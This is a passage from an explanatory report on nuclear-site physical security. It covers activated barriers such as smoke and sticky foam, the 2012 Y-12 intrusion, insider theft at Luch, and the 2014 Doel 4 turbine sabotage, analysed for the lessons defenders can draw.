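Activated barriers stay out of the way until an attack begins, when a site can fill a room with smoke or foam, or raise an obstacle in the attackers' path. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2021) uses the term "dispensable barriers" for materials that take up little space in storage and expand during an attack to fill a room or an opening.

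Most of these materials work at or near the target, so they lengthen the dwell time D. Thompson and Youchison (2024), in *Advanced Reactor Safeguards and Security*, a survey for designers of new reactors, conclude that active systems rarely add much delay unless sites pair them with ordinary barriers. For example, suppose smoke makes every task take five times as long. A thief who could grab an unsecured object in 10 seconds would now need 50, which gives the guards 40 more seconds. If the object sits in a restraint that normally takes 60 seconds to open, the same smoke adds 240 seconds to opening the restraint alone.

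### Effects on sight, movement and handling

Smoke blocks attackers' view, which helps most where they have to find one part of a complicated structure, cross a crowded room or read a combination dial. The most common commercial machines make fog by heating a liquid such as propylene glycol, as concert machines do. Unless the heater stays on, the fog starts late because the heater has to warm up. Mixtures that burn, like those in smoke grenades, make smoke quickly, but the smoke can be harmful to breathe and can corrode equipment.

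Water-based foam looks like soap suds, blocks sight and muffles sound. Scott and Goolsby, in *Materials Applications for Non-Lethal*, trace it to England in the 1920s, where people used it to fight coal-mine fires. Sandia National Laboratories adapted it for nuclear security in the 1970s and later for prisons. Sandia ran 57 tests of a cart-mounted prison system, which could fill a 500-cubic-foot mock cell in 30 seconds. The rising foam blocked the view of a camera inside, and each foot of fresh foam cut sound by 7 to 10 decibels. The foam flows down halls and stairwells, so it needs walls to hold it in place. It also weakens with age, and about 80 percent of the liquid had drained out after 20 minutes.

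Rigid foam starts as a liquid and hardens. It may not have time to set fully during an attack, but even half-set foam can be sticky or slippery and hide what is underneath. Some types give off heat or noxious fumes as they set.

Sticky foam clings to hands and tools, which makes small jobs such as changing a tool much harder. Thompson and Youchison recommend spraying it onto a barrier that attackers have to get through. Slippery liquids make it harder to keep a footing or a grip, for example on a staircase or a knob that takes force to turn.

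Deployable obstacles affect only movement. IAEA examples include rising bollards, pop-up vehicle barriers and underwater screens that an operator lowers with an electric winch. Sites can also consider locking doors remotely once staff have confirmed an attack, though emergency exits then need special care. These obstacles are usually on the route to the target, so they lengthen the travel time R and can help guards deny access.

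### Sticky foam outside the vault

Peter Rand developed sticky foam at Sandia in the late 1970s to protect nuclear material. Rand (1997) explains that foams were preferred because a small container could produce a large volume. Goolsby reports in *Sticky Foam Technology for Less-Than-Lethal Force Situations* that the foam expands to more than 30 times its stored volume and sticks about ten times as strongly as molasses. It also gets stronger as someone works it.

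In late 1992 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, began a project with Sandia to find out whether police and prison officers could use sticky foam. Sandia built a 21-pound dispenser, slung from the shoulder, with a range of 5 to 35 feet. In April 1994 seven trained volunteers played officers and inmates in nine prison scenarios, five in a mock cell and four in a day room, and took part in five general police tests. Observers from Sandia, the American Correctional Association and Florida's prison service judged the results.

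The foam reduced the force that officers needed against a single inmate, but they always had to use some. It made fights between several inmates harder to control. Most scenarios used up two full dispensers. The volunteers hit their targets at up to 25 feet, and nobody sprayed an inmate above the waist. They wore full protective gear, so the trial couldn't show how the foam would affect people in ordinary clothes. Goolsby thought the greatest liability was that the foam could cover someone's face and suffocate them, and emergency methods for clearing a face still needed testing. In a separate skin test, removing the foam took about 15 to 50 seconds per square inch.

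US Marines took the foam guns to Somalia in early 1995 to protect the withdrawal of United Nations troops. Sandia's *Sticky foam as a less-than-lethal technology* (1996) says the Marines "successfully used" them, but Lorenz (1996), in *Non-Lethal Force*, reports only limited use at night, to strengthen other barriers in the last hours of the withdrawal. The rules of engagement allowed the foam only where troops could already use deadly force, which left little reason to choose it. Training had also shown that the foam worked poorly against people, because troops who tried to arrest someone covered in it would probably get stuck too.

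These results count against sticky foam as a weapon more than as a barrier. Police and soldiers had to hit a moving person and then take hold of them. In a vault, fixed nozzles can point at a container, and guards don't have to touch anyone until the attackers give up or try to leave. Lorenz also thought the foam was best used with other barriers to block an area.

### From the alarm to the cleanup

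Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois was the first DOE site to install Sandia's smoke system. Ronald Timm, whose cost estimate POGO later used in the argument over the Oak Ridge berm, managed the project. *Physical Protection System Activated Barriers*, a 1984 paper by Timm, Zinneman and colleagues, describes how officers would use the system.

Sensors are placed in three rings: at the site perimeter, inside the building and just outside the protected room. When a sensor raises an alarm, the video system stores images from that moment and plays them beside the live picture, so that an officer can see what set it off. One officer, in the main alarm station, follows the intruders on video. A second, in a backup station, watches the entrance to the room they seem to be heading for, which gives the officers a chance to release the smoke before the intruders start to break into it.

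Either officer can arm the system and then fire it. Arming it sets off a loud warning for anyone working in the room. Firing it releases the smoke and shuts down the ventilation, because the smoke lasts only while its particles stay in the air. Restraints over the material stop an intruder from grabbing it as the smoke spreads, which gives guards more time to gather. Staff need about a week to clean up afterward.

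At the invented site, an attacker detected at the fence needs 480 seconds to reach the target. Operators take 100 seconds to assess the alarm, which leaves the officers 380 seconds to set off the smoke. If sensors first detect the attacker 240 seconds from the target, the officers have 140 seconds. The smoke also needs part of that time to fill the room.

Argonne's engineers chose smoke over water-based, rigid and sticky foam. In *An Activated Barrier for Protection of Special Nuclear Materials in Vital Areas*, Timm, Miranda and colleagues rated smoke good for persistence, safety and cost, whereas water-based foam did not last as well and an accidental release of rigid or sticky foam would have bad consequences. They said the smoke system provided about ten times the delay of a fixed barrier. The earlier paper by Timm and colleagues put its cost at about $200,000, less than a fifth of the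 cost of getting the same delay from fixed barriers.

The tenfold figure includes the restraints, so it does not contradict the later finding that smoke alone adds little. But neither Argonne paper describes the tests that produced this figure, and both promote a system that the laboratory had just installed. Thompson and Youchison are more cautious, warning that the delay from active systems varies widely between applications and advising designers to test each one.

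### Who or what should trigger the release?

A person can tell an attack from a fault but may hesitate or decide too late. An automatic trigger is faster, but it will also respond to some events that are not attacks. Thompson and Youchison would base the choice on how much harm a mistaken release could do. A fogger in a room with smooth surfaces and no important equipment could fire automatically. Where the release might injure staff, spread contamination or shut down a reactor, they prefer that a person decide, and they recommend requiring two people for the most serious cases.

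Some barriers need no sensor or operator. American City & County's *Stuck on Security* describes doors filled with sticky foam. When attackers break the doors open, the foam bursts out when and where the site needs it. Some of the article's praise for the delay comes from Timm, whose company makes and installs the doors. The IAEA considers passive designs like this relatively simple and inexpensive.

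Argonne's engineers also suggested a barrier that would "fire or fail" if all its control lines went dead. That would protect against an attack on the wiring, but an ordinary electrical fault might then fill the room with smoke.

Fire engineers face the same choice. *Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2020), guidance from the British trade body FIA, summarizes standards for systems that put out fires with gas. They recommend waiting until two detectors have signaled a fire, and then up to 30 seconds more, before releasing the gas. To see the drawback of requiring two signals, suppose each of two independent detectors picks up 95 percent of attacks and gives a false signal on one day in a hundred.

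| Rule for release | Attacks that trigger it | Average time between accidental releases |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector is enough | 99.75 percent | About 50 days |
| Both must signal on the same day | 90.25 percent | About 27 years |

Requiring both detectors to trigger nearly eliminates accidental activations, but the barrier then fails in almost one attack in ten. An officer who checks the cameras before activating the barrier serves the same purpose as the second detector, but has better judgment and responds more slowly.

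### Failed releases and accidental ones

The invented thief who needs only 60 seconds at the target finishes at 540 seconds, a minute before the guards arrive. If the site installed a barrier that adds 10 minutes and fires in 90 percent of attacks, the thief would finish those attacks at 1,140 seconds, nine minutes after the guards arrive. In the other 10 percent, the thief would still finish at 540 seconds.

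The guards arrive too late in one attack in ten, but a planner who adds the average delay of nine minutes to the timeline will conclude that they always arrive with eight minutes to spare. A barrier that added 20 minutes and fired just as often would raise the average delay to 18 minutes, but the guards would still arrive too late in one attack in ten.

A second barrier of the same kind would cut the failures to one in a hundred if it were independent of the first, but the two might share a power supply or an operator. If a shared fault disables both in 5 percent of attacks, adding more barriers with the same fault can't reduce the failure rate below 5 percent. Thompson and Youchison also point out that an active system's chance of failure is hard to estimate. They advise designers to install independent backups or ensure that the ordinary barriers provide enough delay without the active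 system.

Adding backup units makes accidental releases more frequent. If each unit releases by accident once a century on average, a site with 50 units can expect one accidental release every two years, and a site with 100 can expect one a year. If the site with 50 units is attacked once a century, its staff will clean up after about 50 accidents for every attack.

Many aircraft hangars have foam systems to put out fuel fires, and two surveys have counted how many discharges were responses to fires. *Review of Foam Fire Suppression System Discharges in Aircraft Hangars* (Milke, Brondum and colleagues, 2021) collected reports of 233 discharges between 2004 and 2020, mostly at US military hangars. Only one was a response to a fire, 201 were accidental, and the cause of the other 31 was unknown. Faults in the foam systems caused 88 discharges and weather caused 40. An earlier University of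 Maryland survey (2019), which drew on insurers and airport service companies, found that fires caused 37 of 174 discharges, so the proportion depends heavily on who reports.

Hangar systems usually discharge without a human decision, so a nuclear site where officers control the release should have fewer accidental discharges per unit. It will still have few genuine discharges to compare with the accidental ones, because attacks on nuclear sites are even rarer than hangar fires.

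One of the hangar accidents, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on January 8, 2014, was fatal. A pipe broke after a long freeze, and the flowing water set off the foam system, as a sprinkler putting out a fire would have. Foam filled the hangar about 17 feet deep. Weaver (2014), in *Commander Directed Investigation Findings and Conclusions*, explains that engineers could set the water detectors to wait up to 90 seconds before releasing foam. A short wait made false releases more likely, while a long one could let a fire damage aircraft. In 2013, Eglin's detectors were set to 54 and 59 seconds.

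Workers tried twice to stop the release but failed, partly because they did not understand the abort controls. A contractor had prepared a training slideshow after an accidental release in 2012, but none of the hangar workers whom Weaver's team interviewed had seen it. Everyone got out safely, but four contractors then went back in against instructions and took an elevator down into the foam. They lost sight of one another, and one of them died.

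### Do the benefits outweigh the hazards?

Suffocation is the most serious objection. Sandia had tested water-based foam on a breathing simulator, which took in at most 17.5 milliliters of liquid in an hour, below the 25 milliliters at which doctors begin to worry about pneumonia. But the simulator breathed only through its mouth and did not move, while the men at Eglin were trying to find a way out. Weaver did not have the autopsy report, but presumed that the contractor had lost consciousness from a blow, panic or lack of air and then drowned or suffocated. Foam that passes a breathing test can still kill someone who cannot see or call for help. Argonne's smoke appears safer, since animals that breathed it showed obvious discomfort but no lasting harm.

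Barriers can also hinder the guards, who would be as blind in the smoke as the attackers. This matters less if the guards only need to contain thieves, because they can wait outside. If the attackers are trying to release radioactive material, the guards may have to go in while the smoke is still thick. This may be one reason why the IAEA thinks dispensable barriers might work better against theft than sabotage. Argonne's engineers were more optimistic and expected a similar gain against both.

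Damage and cleanup can cost more than the equipment. Damage averaged about $107,000 per discharge across the 89 accidental hangar discharges with a reported figure, not counting cleanup. In a contaminated room, everything that staff wipe up after a release may be radioactive waste. The cleanup also makes it hard to test the whole system by firing it. The barriers need upkeep between releases because some materials have a short shelf life and sticky foam can separate if nobody mixes it. Suppliers may also go out of business during the decades that a reactor operates.

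The main reply is that activated barriers add delay where a site may have the least. Once attackers reach unsecured material, they may need only seconds there, and the walls they have already passed will not slow them down. Smoke and restraints also suit old buildings that cannot take heavier walls. Argonne installed its equipment in less than a month, after several months of design.

This reply is convincing for a locked store that staff seldom enter and where guards can wait outside. It is much weaker for a busy processing room, where an accidental release could trap workers and where attackers may want to do damage on the spot. Even in a store, a planner should count on the barrier only if the site could survive its failure.

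### Current use and development

DOE has used sticky and rigid foams since the 1970s, according to Ulibarri's *LDRD final report on nonflammable deterrent materials*. The report covers a Sandia project to find replacements, because the existing foams had problems with toxicity, fire and extreme temperatures. Sandia also installed water-based foam at US embassies to slow rioters and keep them from starting fires. In 2026, contracts that still incorporate DOE's 2021 order require both active and passive denial systems but let each site choose the equipment.

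Fog machines are now easy to buy, and shops use them as burglar alarms that fill a room with fog. Sticky foam is harder to obtain. Thompson and Youchison concluded in September 2024 that it was very effective but might need new research to find readily available materials. They advised companies designing reactors to lay spare power and communication lines during construction, so that operators could add activated barriers later without an expensive refit. They also saw remotely operated guns as one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of guards, as long as a solid barrier holds the attackers in view long enough for an officer to decide whether to fire.

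## What did the 2012 Y-12 intrusion show?

The 2012 intrusion at Y-12 showed that guards can lose much of their time to respond even when the sensors work. On July 28, three peace activists set off several alarms as they cut through four fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium store at Oak Ridge. The first officer sent to the scene did not notice them until they walked up to his car to surrender. The activists never tried to get inside, so the intrusion tested how well the site detected and assessed an attack, but not how long the store's walls would hold.

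### From the ridge to the wall

Megan Rice was an 82-year-old Catholic nun, and Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed were Army veterans. They got through the fences at around 4:20 a.m., according to *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing on the lessons of the intrusion.

The outermost fence ran along a ridge and had no-trespassing signs but no sensors. Three more fences stood close to the store, with the sensors among them. At a September 2012 hearing, Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, said that officers should have seen several sensors go off and that guards should have arrived within a minute or two, before the intruders could do anything to the wall (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013).

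The sensors went off, but according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), one officer missed the intruders on camera and another silenced an alarm without looking outside. The first officer was at a post inside the store, right beside the point of entry, and checked the fences with a camera that could turn and zoom. It showed two of the intruders, who had already come through the first sensored fence and were cutting the next one.

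At the storage building, the activists hung banners and prayed, according to The Guardian's *Nun's sabotage conviction for nuclear facility break-in overturned by court* (2015). They also painted slogans, splashed blood and beat on the wall with a hammer. Guards mistook the hammering for maintenance work, because they said workers often turned up in the dark without warning. Site officials said the guards' employer helped approve such work, and the Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts.

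The first officer to arrive stayed in his car briefly, answering a supervisor's phone call. After he noticed the activists, they offered him bread and read him a message about turning weapons into something life-giving, according to Justia's *United States v. Walli* (2015). He did not draw his weapon, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and took control, but the first officer looked away when he was supposed to be covering the supervisor. Guards locked down the protected area and searched it for other intruders, and the Inspector General's agents made the arrests.

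The government has kept the exact times classified, so outsiders cannot work out how late the guards were. Even the official record has gaps, because the first two responders got their orders by cell phone. Site rules called for encrypted radios, which would have allowed the site to record what everyone said.

### Broken cameras and false alarms

The fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. DOE required sites to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category that allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, treated its cameras as critical.

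Routine tests also missed a broken feature because staff checked only that each device was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. Nobody could tell the DOE Office of Inspector General how long the feature had been broken. A security officer believed it would have revealed the intruders before they cut the last fence if it had been working.

The repairs were fairly easy. Glenn Podonsky, who ran DOE's internal inspections, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that one camera took 24 hours to fix and another only needed someone to reset a circuit breaker. Gregory Friedman, the Inspector General, suspected the second fault was more complicated than that. By March 2013, camera repairs at Y-12 took an average of six and a half hours.

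Squirrels and other animals caused many false alarms, and Friedman thought the guards had become numb to them. If a site had 100 false alarms a day and one real intrusion every ten years, its officers would deal with about 365,000 false alarms for every intrusion, and an officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right. Still, guards can keep checking. Representative Cory Gardner told the hearing that he had watched staff at an Air Force missile base investigate alarms that tumbleweeds set off several times a day.

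False alarms take longer to check when cameras are broken. When a camera at Y-12 failed, the site was supposed to use a "compensatory measure," such as sending an officer to look. Suppose 20 of the 100 daily alarms come from a stretch of fence with no working camera, and each visit takes ten minutes. Officers will spend three hours and 20 minutes a day checking alarms set off by animals, and may start to skip visits even though they have no other way to check that stretch. A senior NNSA official told the Inspector General that the overuse of these measures, together with the false alarms, might have made the guards complacent.

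The lost time makes both denial of access and denial of task harder. In the earlier timing example, officers assess the alarm in 100 seconds, and the guards deny the task with 120 seconds to spare. If a broken camera stretches the assessment to 300 seconds, the guards arrive 80 seconds too late. To deny the task, the site would then need a dwell time of more than 320 seconds, instead of more than 120. Removing 200 seconds' worth of barriers would have the same effect.

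Another barrier at Y-12 might have made up some of the lost time. NNSA had planned one around the store but dropped it before the building was finished in 2008. One official told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the building's features made the barrier unnecessary, while others blamed the budget. The Inspector General thought it would have delayed the activists and perhaps stopped them, but extra delay is useful only if someone acts on the alarm.

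### Two contractors and little oversight

B&W Y-12 ran the site and maintained its cameras and sensors, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who reviewed DOE's security after the intrusion, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that each company could blame the other. Guards often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

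The companies also disagreed about an $85 million program to install new security equipment. WSI raised many concerns and recommended delaying some of the work, but the project manager left many of the problems for later. B&W had maintenance workers install the new equipment without hiring more workers, so the backlog of repairs on the old equipment grew.

Meanwhile, fewer guards were patrolling. In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, mainly because it expected new technology and changes to the site to reduce costs. WSI stopped its nightly interior patrols and reduced its roving patrols. It also planned to cut 70 jobs, but dropped that plan after the intrusion. NNSA had built the new store partly to depend less on guards. Walls and cameras can replace some guards, but Y-12 was reducing patrols while some of its cameras were broken.

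Federal officials knew about the broken equipment from a daily list, but neither they nor the contractors worked out how the faults together affected security. Some officials told the Inspector General that they could not make the contractor carry out repairs while compensatory measures were in place. One said that officials had orders not to evaluate how contractors did their work.

This approach was known as "eyes on, hands off." Neile Miller, NNSA's acting head, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that nobody had meant to stop federal staff from overseeing contractors, and that the message had become confused as it passed down through the agency. That explanation is hard to accept in full because, as Representative Bill Johnson pointed out, the official in charge of NNSA's weapons programs had publicly said he aspired to "eyes on, hands off" oversight about a week before the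 intrusion.

Y-12 had received good ratings until then. A DOE assessment in May 2012 found that its systems were very likely to detect intruders. This finding was probably right, since the alarms went off in July, but the assessment did not cover how the guards would respond.

The weaknesses were not new. Podonsky's inspectors had found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008. The site had addressed them by 2009, but Podonsky believed conditions then got worse again. Sandra Finan, the Air Force general who led NNSA's review after the intrusion, found that staff across the agency tended to take a quick action, mark the problem as solved and move on. She also found that middle managers kept bad news from senior officials. In 2003, GAO had already reported many of the same weaknesses in NNSA's oversight.

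Finan wanted NNSA's headquarters staff to check the contractors' work, because federal employees based at a site tended to identify with it. She also recommended a clear line of authority over security from the head of NNSA down to each site. Poneman said in March 2013 that NNSA had already established that line of authority. Finan thought changing the culture would take years, and she was not yet ready to call the progress adequate.

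### Would an armed group have had the same head start?

Poneman stressed that there were "many, many layers" between the outermost fence and the nuclear material. The activists had passed only the weakest. They still faced the concrete shell, the vault door, and the racks and boxes inside, and three people with bolt cutters and a hammer were unlikely to get through those. They had not reached the target as the earlier timing examples define it, so neither denial of access nor denial of task had failed.

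Critics were more worried about what other intruders could have done. Rice was in the audience at the September hearing, and Representative Joe Barton thanked her for exposing the site's problems. If she had been a terrorist, he said, "the Lord only knows what could have happened." His argument depends on whether the guards would have made the same mistakes against armed attackers.

| What went wrong | Would it have helped an armed group? |
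|---|---|
| Officers did not check the fence alarms properly | Yes, because they did not know who had set off the alarms |
| An officer missed the intruders on camera | Probably, although a larger group would be easier to see |
| Guards mistook hammering for maintenance | Not for long, because breaking through thick concrete would be hard to mistake for routine work |
| The first officer to arrive did not take control | Probably less, because visible weapons would have shown that this was an attack |

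An armed group would therefore probably have reached the wall unchallenged, but would have been much harder to miss once it began to break in. The wall would then have needed to hold long enough for guards to stop the group. Suppose the guards at an invented site ignore the fence alarms and respond only when attackers start on the wall. The guards still need 600 seconds, and the attackers need 240 seconds at the target once they are through the wall.

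| Time to get through the wall | Attackers finish | Result when guards arrive at 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 900 seconds | 1,140 seconds | Access denied, with 300 seconds to spare |
| 400 seconds | 640 seconds | Access not denied, but task denied with 40 seconds to spare |
| 300 seconds | 540 seconds | Guards arrive 60 seconds too late |

So a strong enough wall can make up for a perimeter that gives no useful warning. This is the best argument for the officials' view, and it may well hold for Y-12. But the public cannot check it without knowing how long the store would withstand an attack. The activists did not try to enter the store, so the fact that they didn't get in is not evidence either way.

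Even a very strong wall would not restore everything the guards had lost. A group that reached the building unnoticed could take up positions around it, and the guards might then have to fight their way to the stored material.

Finan drew a different lesson. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that NNSA had assumed guards who could fight terrorists could also handle lesser threats such as protests, and that the intrusion had shown this assumption was wrong. Her explanation fits the first officer's confusion better than it fits the missed alarms. Guards have to assess an alarm correctly whether protesters or terrorists caused it, so the missed alarms also showed a weakness against the terrorists Y-12 had prepared for.

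The guards could have used force. Friedman told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that sharpshooters at the site said they might have shot the activists if they had seen them clearly. Better cameras would have helped the guards find the intruders. Because good assessment protects people who are not attackers as well as the material, the cameras would also have needed to show that the intruders were an elderly nun and two men with no visible weapons.

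### Dismissals and new contracts

The government shut the facility for 15 days while it investigated, and the intrusion delayed a shipment due that afternoon, according to the federal appeals court opinion in the activists' case, *United States v. Michael Walli* (Sixth Circuit, 2015). Y-12's plant manager and its chief operating officer retired 12 days after the intrusion. Six of the contractors' top executives responsible for security and the leaders of the guard force also lost their positions. By March 2013, DOE had removed its three top nuclear security officials at headquarters from their roles and reassigned or removed three federal employees at the site.

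NNSA first placed the guards under the company that ran the site, making one contractor responsible for both guards and equipment. WSI then lost its contract, and NNSA chose a new company to run Y-12. NNSA also began judging contractors on security in every task, so that a company could not earn full credit for production work it had done insecurely.

At least one guard had been fired by September 2012, when members of Congress complained that nobody seemed to have been. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* reports that Kirk Garland, who had worked at nuclear weapons sites for 30 years, received a dismissal letter dated August 10. POGO argued that Garland was the one person who had done his job, because he had apprehended the activists, but the Inspector General credited the supervisor with securing the scene. Whatever mistakes Garland made, he had no control over the broken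 cameras or the repair budget.

DOE sent inspectors to Y-12 after the intrusion, and one of them found a copy of a security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that the inspectors suspended testing and rewrote the questions. In February 2013, the office confirmed in testimony that the test and its answers had reached the guards who were supposed to take it. Contractor staff said they had not intended to cheat, which the Inspector General found hard to believe. If the inspectors had not noticed the copy, they would have learned little from the test about what the guards knew.

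### The sabotage convictions

Prosecutors first charged the three activists with trespassing and property offenses, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012). They later added a charge under the Sabotage Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison and requires intent to harm the national defense. According to the National Catholic Reporter's *Appellate court reverses Oak Ridge Plowshares sabotage conviction*, a jury in 2013 convicted all three of sabotage and damaging government property, and a judge sentenced them in February 2014. Walli and Boertje-Obed each received 62 months, and Rice received 35.

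The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the sabotage convictions two to one in May 2015. The activists had caused about $8,000 of damage, but the majority held that they lacked the intent the law required. Judge Raymond Kethledge wrote that their actions had "zero effect" on the country's ability to wage war or defend itself, according to Courthouse News. He added that bad publicity for Y-12 did not amount to harming the national defense. The court upheld the convictions for property damage but threw out all the sentences and sent the cases back to the lower court.

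The judges were deciding whether three protesters had committed sabotage, not whether the guards could have stopped a capable thief. An intrusion can expose a serious weakness in a site's security without harming the national defense, so the ruling doesn't support the officials who thought the uranium had been safe.

### The perimeter since 2012

Y-12 made some changes quickly. By September 2012 it had repaired its cameras, increased patrols and greatly reduced false alarms, according to Poneman. The site also began to install more fortifications around the store.

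Getting all the equipment to work together was harder. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes the Inspector General's finding that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on its physical security system without meeting NNSA's requirement for a comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security and access controls. This matters because the sensors worked in 2012, but the people and cameras that were supposed to identify the cause of the alarms failed to do so.

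NNSA finished a larger project in June 2026. The Department of Energy's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026) announces a new entry building, six new sectors of sensors and other security technology, and three renovated ones. The project also cut the high-security area by about 70 acres. NNSA expects to save between $300 million and $500 million, because workers can now clean up old buildings outside the boundary without special security clearances.

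A smaller area should be easier to watch, and new equipment should break down less often at first. But the perimeter the activists got past at the store was only a few years old, and some of the equipment there was fairly new. Whether the latest perimeter works better will depend on how quickly Y-12 repairs it and how carefully officers check its alarms. The Department of Energy's announcement of the project included no figures for either.

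## What if the attacker already has permission to enter?

An insider, meaning someone with permission to enter a site, can pass its fences and guards without setting off an alarm. Barriers meant to delay an intruder until guards arrive do not help if nobody has alerted the guards, so the site has to rely on measures at the target that also apply to trusted staff. These include working in pairs, weighing the material and searching people as they leave.

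Insiders are probably the main source of nuclear theft. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The record may understate the problem, because a careful insider's theft is more likely than an armed raid to go undetected.

### Checks on trusted staff

A site can start by limiting what each person may handle. If one employee weighs the uranium, another keeps the records and a third hands out the material, none of them can easily steal some and hide the loss alone. A two-person rule also requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone works with the material. Each must be able to see what the other is doing and know the job well enough to notice when something is wrong. AI developers can apply a similar rule to model weights by splitting a decryption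 key among several holders.

Seals show whether someone has opened a container, but don't stop anyone from opening it. They save work, because staff who find a seal intact may not need to measure the contents again. Skipping that measurement is risky if the seal is easy to tamper with undetected. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in which researchers tampered with every type in ways that the usual inspections would have missed.

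Guards at the exits can search bags and have staff walk through portal monitors, which are doorway-sized radiation detectors. A Livermore security expert told Bunn about testing one company's monitor with a radioactive sample that the company was confident the monitor would detect. The monitor missed the sample three times out of five.

Material accounting compares how much material a site should have with how much it does have. Staff measure the stock at the start and end of a period, and record everything that arrives or leaves in between:

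Inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the difference would be zero. In practice, scales are slightly off and some material sticks to equipment or ends up in waste, so the site has to decide how large a difference it will accept without investigating.

### Leonid Smirnov and the missing uranium

Leonid Smirnov was a chemical engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, he had worked there for more than 25 years, and his job was to weigh highly enriched uranium, account for it and issue it to research teams. Potter and Sokova (2002) judged his 1992 theft to be the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union serious enough to matter for the spread of nuclear weapons.

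Smirnov described the theft in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. Prices were rising much faster than his salary, and he had read a newspaper article about people who stole 1,200 grams of uranium. He hoped to make at most $500, about two years' pay, and wanted a new refrigerator and stove. Between May and September he took one or two small vials at a time, often during his colleagues' smoking breaks, and kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony. It was enriched to about 90 percent. Investigators later weighed it at 1,538 grams, or about 26 vials at roughly 60 grams each.

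Luch's accounts did not reveal the theft because the laboratory expected to lose about 3 percent of the uranium during processing. Smirnov wasted less than that and kept some of the difference. He also weighed the uranium and did the accounting himself, so the records depended on his honesty. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched his bag.

Police caught Smirnov by chance in October. By his own account, he was waiting for a train to Moscow, where he planned to look for a buyer, and met some neighbors police suspected of stealing batteries from their factory. Officers stopped the group and found his lead-lined containers. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different version, in which police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. The police were not looking for uranium in either version. He received three years' probation.

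The stolen uranium contained about 1.4 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the five kilograms that would put uranium metal in Category I under US rules. At the same pace, Smirnov would have stolen that much in a little over a year.

### Why delay does not stop a slow theft

Guards have minutes to stop an assault, but Smirnov's theft lasted about three and a half months. If Luch had kept its uranium in a container that took ten extra minutes to open, his 26 removals would have taken four hours and 20 minutes longer in total. A heavy container helps even less if opening it is part of the thief's job. The extra minutes help mainly if a colleague might walk in before the thief has finished.

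The time that matters is how long the site takes to notice that material is missing. Call this L, and suppose a thief wants an amount Q and takes r each month. The theft lasts Q/r months, so the site can stop it before the thief has everything only if:

L < Q/r

A thief who takes less at a time leaves smaller gaps in the accounts, which are harder to tell from ordinary waste, but the theft takes longer and gives the site more time to detect it.

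Accountants can catch a patient thief by adding up losses over many months. At an invented workshop, ordinary losses average 200 grams a month, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 50 grams. Managers investigate only if a month's loss exceeds 400 grams. A thief who takes 50 grams a month raises the average loss to 250, which will almost never trigger an investigation. The running total gives the theft away more clearly:

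| Months | Expected loss without theft | Standard deviation of the total | Expected loss with theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 g | 50 g | 250 g |
| 4 | 800 g | 100 g | 1,000 g |
| 9 | 1,800 g | 150 g | 2,250 g |
| 16 | 3,200 g | 200 g | 4,000 g |

After one month, the theft has raised the total by one standard deviation, which could easily be chance. After nine months, it has raised the total by three standard deviations, which should make managers suspicious. Ordinary variations partly cancel out over time, while the stolen amounts add up.

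By then, though, the thief has 450 grams. Accounting can end a slow theft but cannot prevent its early stages or recover what has already left. It also needs accurate records from before the theft began. If the thief had been stealing all along, managers would think a loss of 250 grams a month was normal. A scale that always reads slightly wrong could also make it look as if material were being stolen. Exit searches can expose the first removal, so a site needs both searches and accounting.

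### The sabotage at Doel 4

A saboteur may need only one chance. On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve by hand at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor in northern Belgium, and drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine. About 65,000 liters ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The loss of oil badly damaged the 1,700-tonne turbine. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and regulators said the incident had not affected the safety of workers or the public, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*.

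The reactor restarted on December 19, after a €30 million repair, according to AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014). The Belgian broadcaster BRF puts the total cost, including lost production, at almost €140 million.

An alarm went off, but Jan Bens, the head of Belgium's nuclear regulator, told members of parliament that the oil drained so fast that a great deal of it was already gone by then (Dierick 2015, *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales*). A slower drain would have given the operators more time, but the valve was there so that staff could move the oil away quickly in a fire.

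Electrabel, which ran the plant, said no outsiders had got in, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). But one member of parliament said that about 60 people had access to the area. BRF reports that the plant had not tailored badge permissions closely enough to each worker's job, and that the area had too few cameras.

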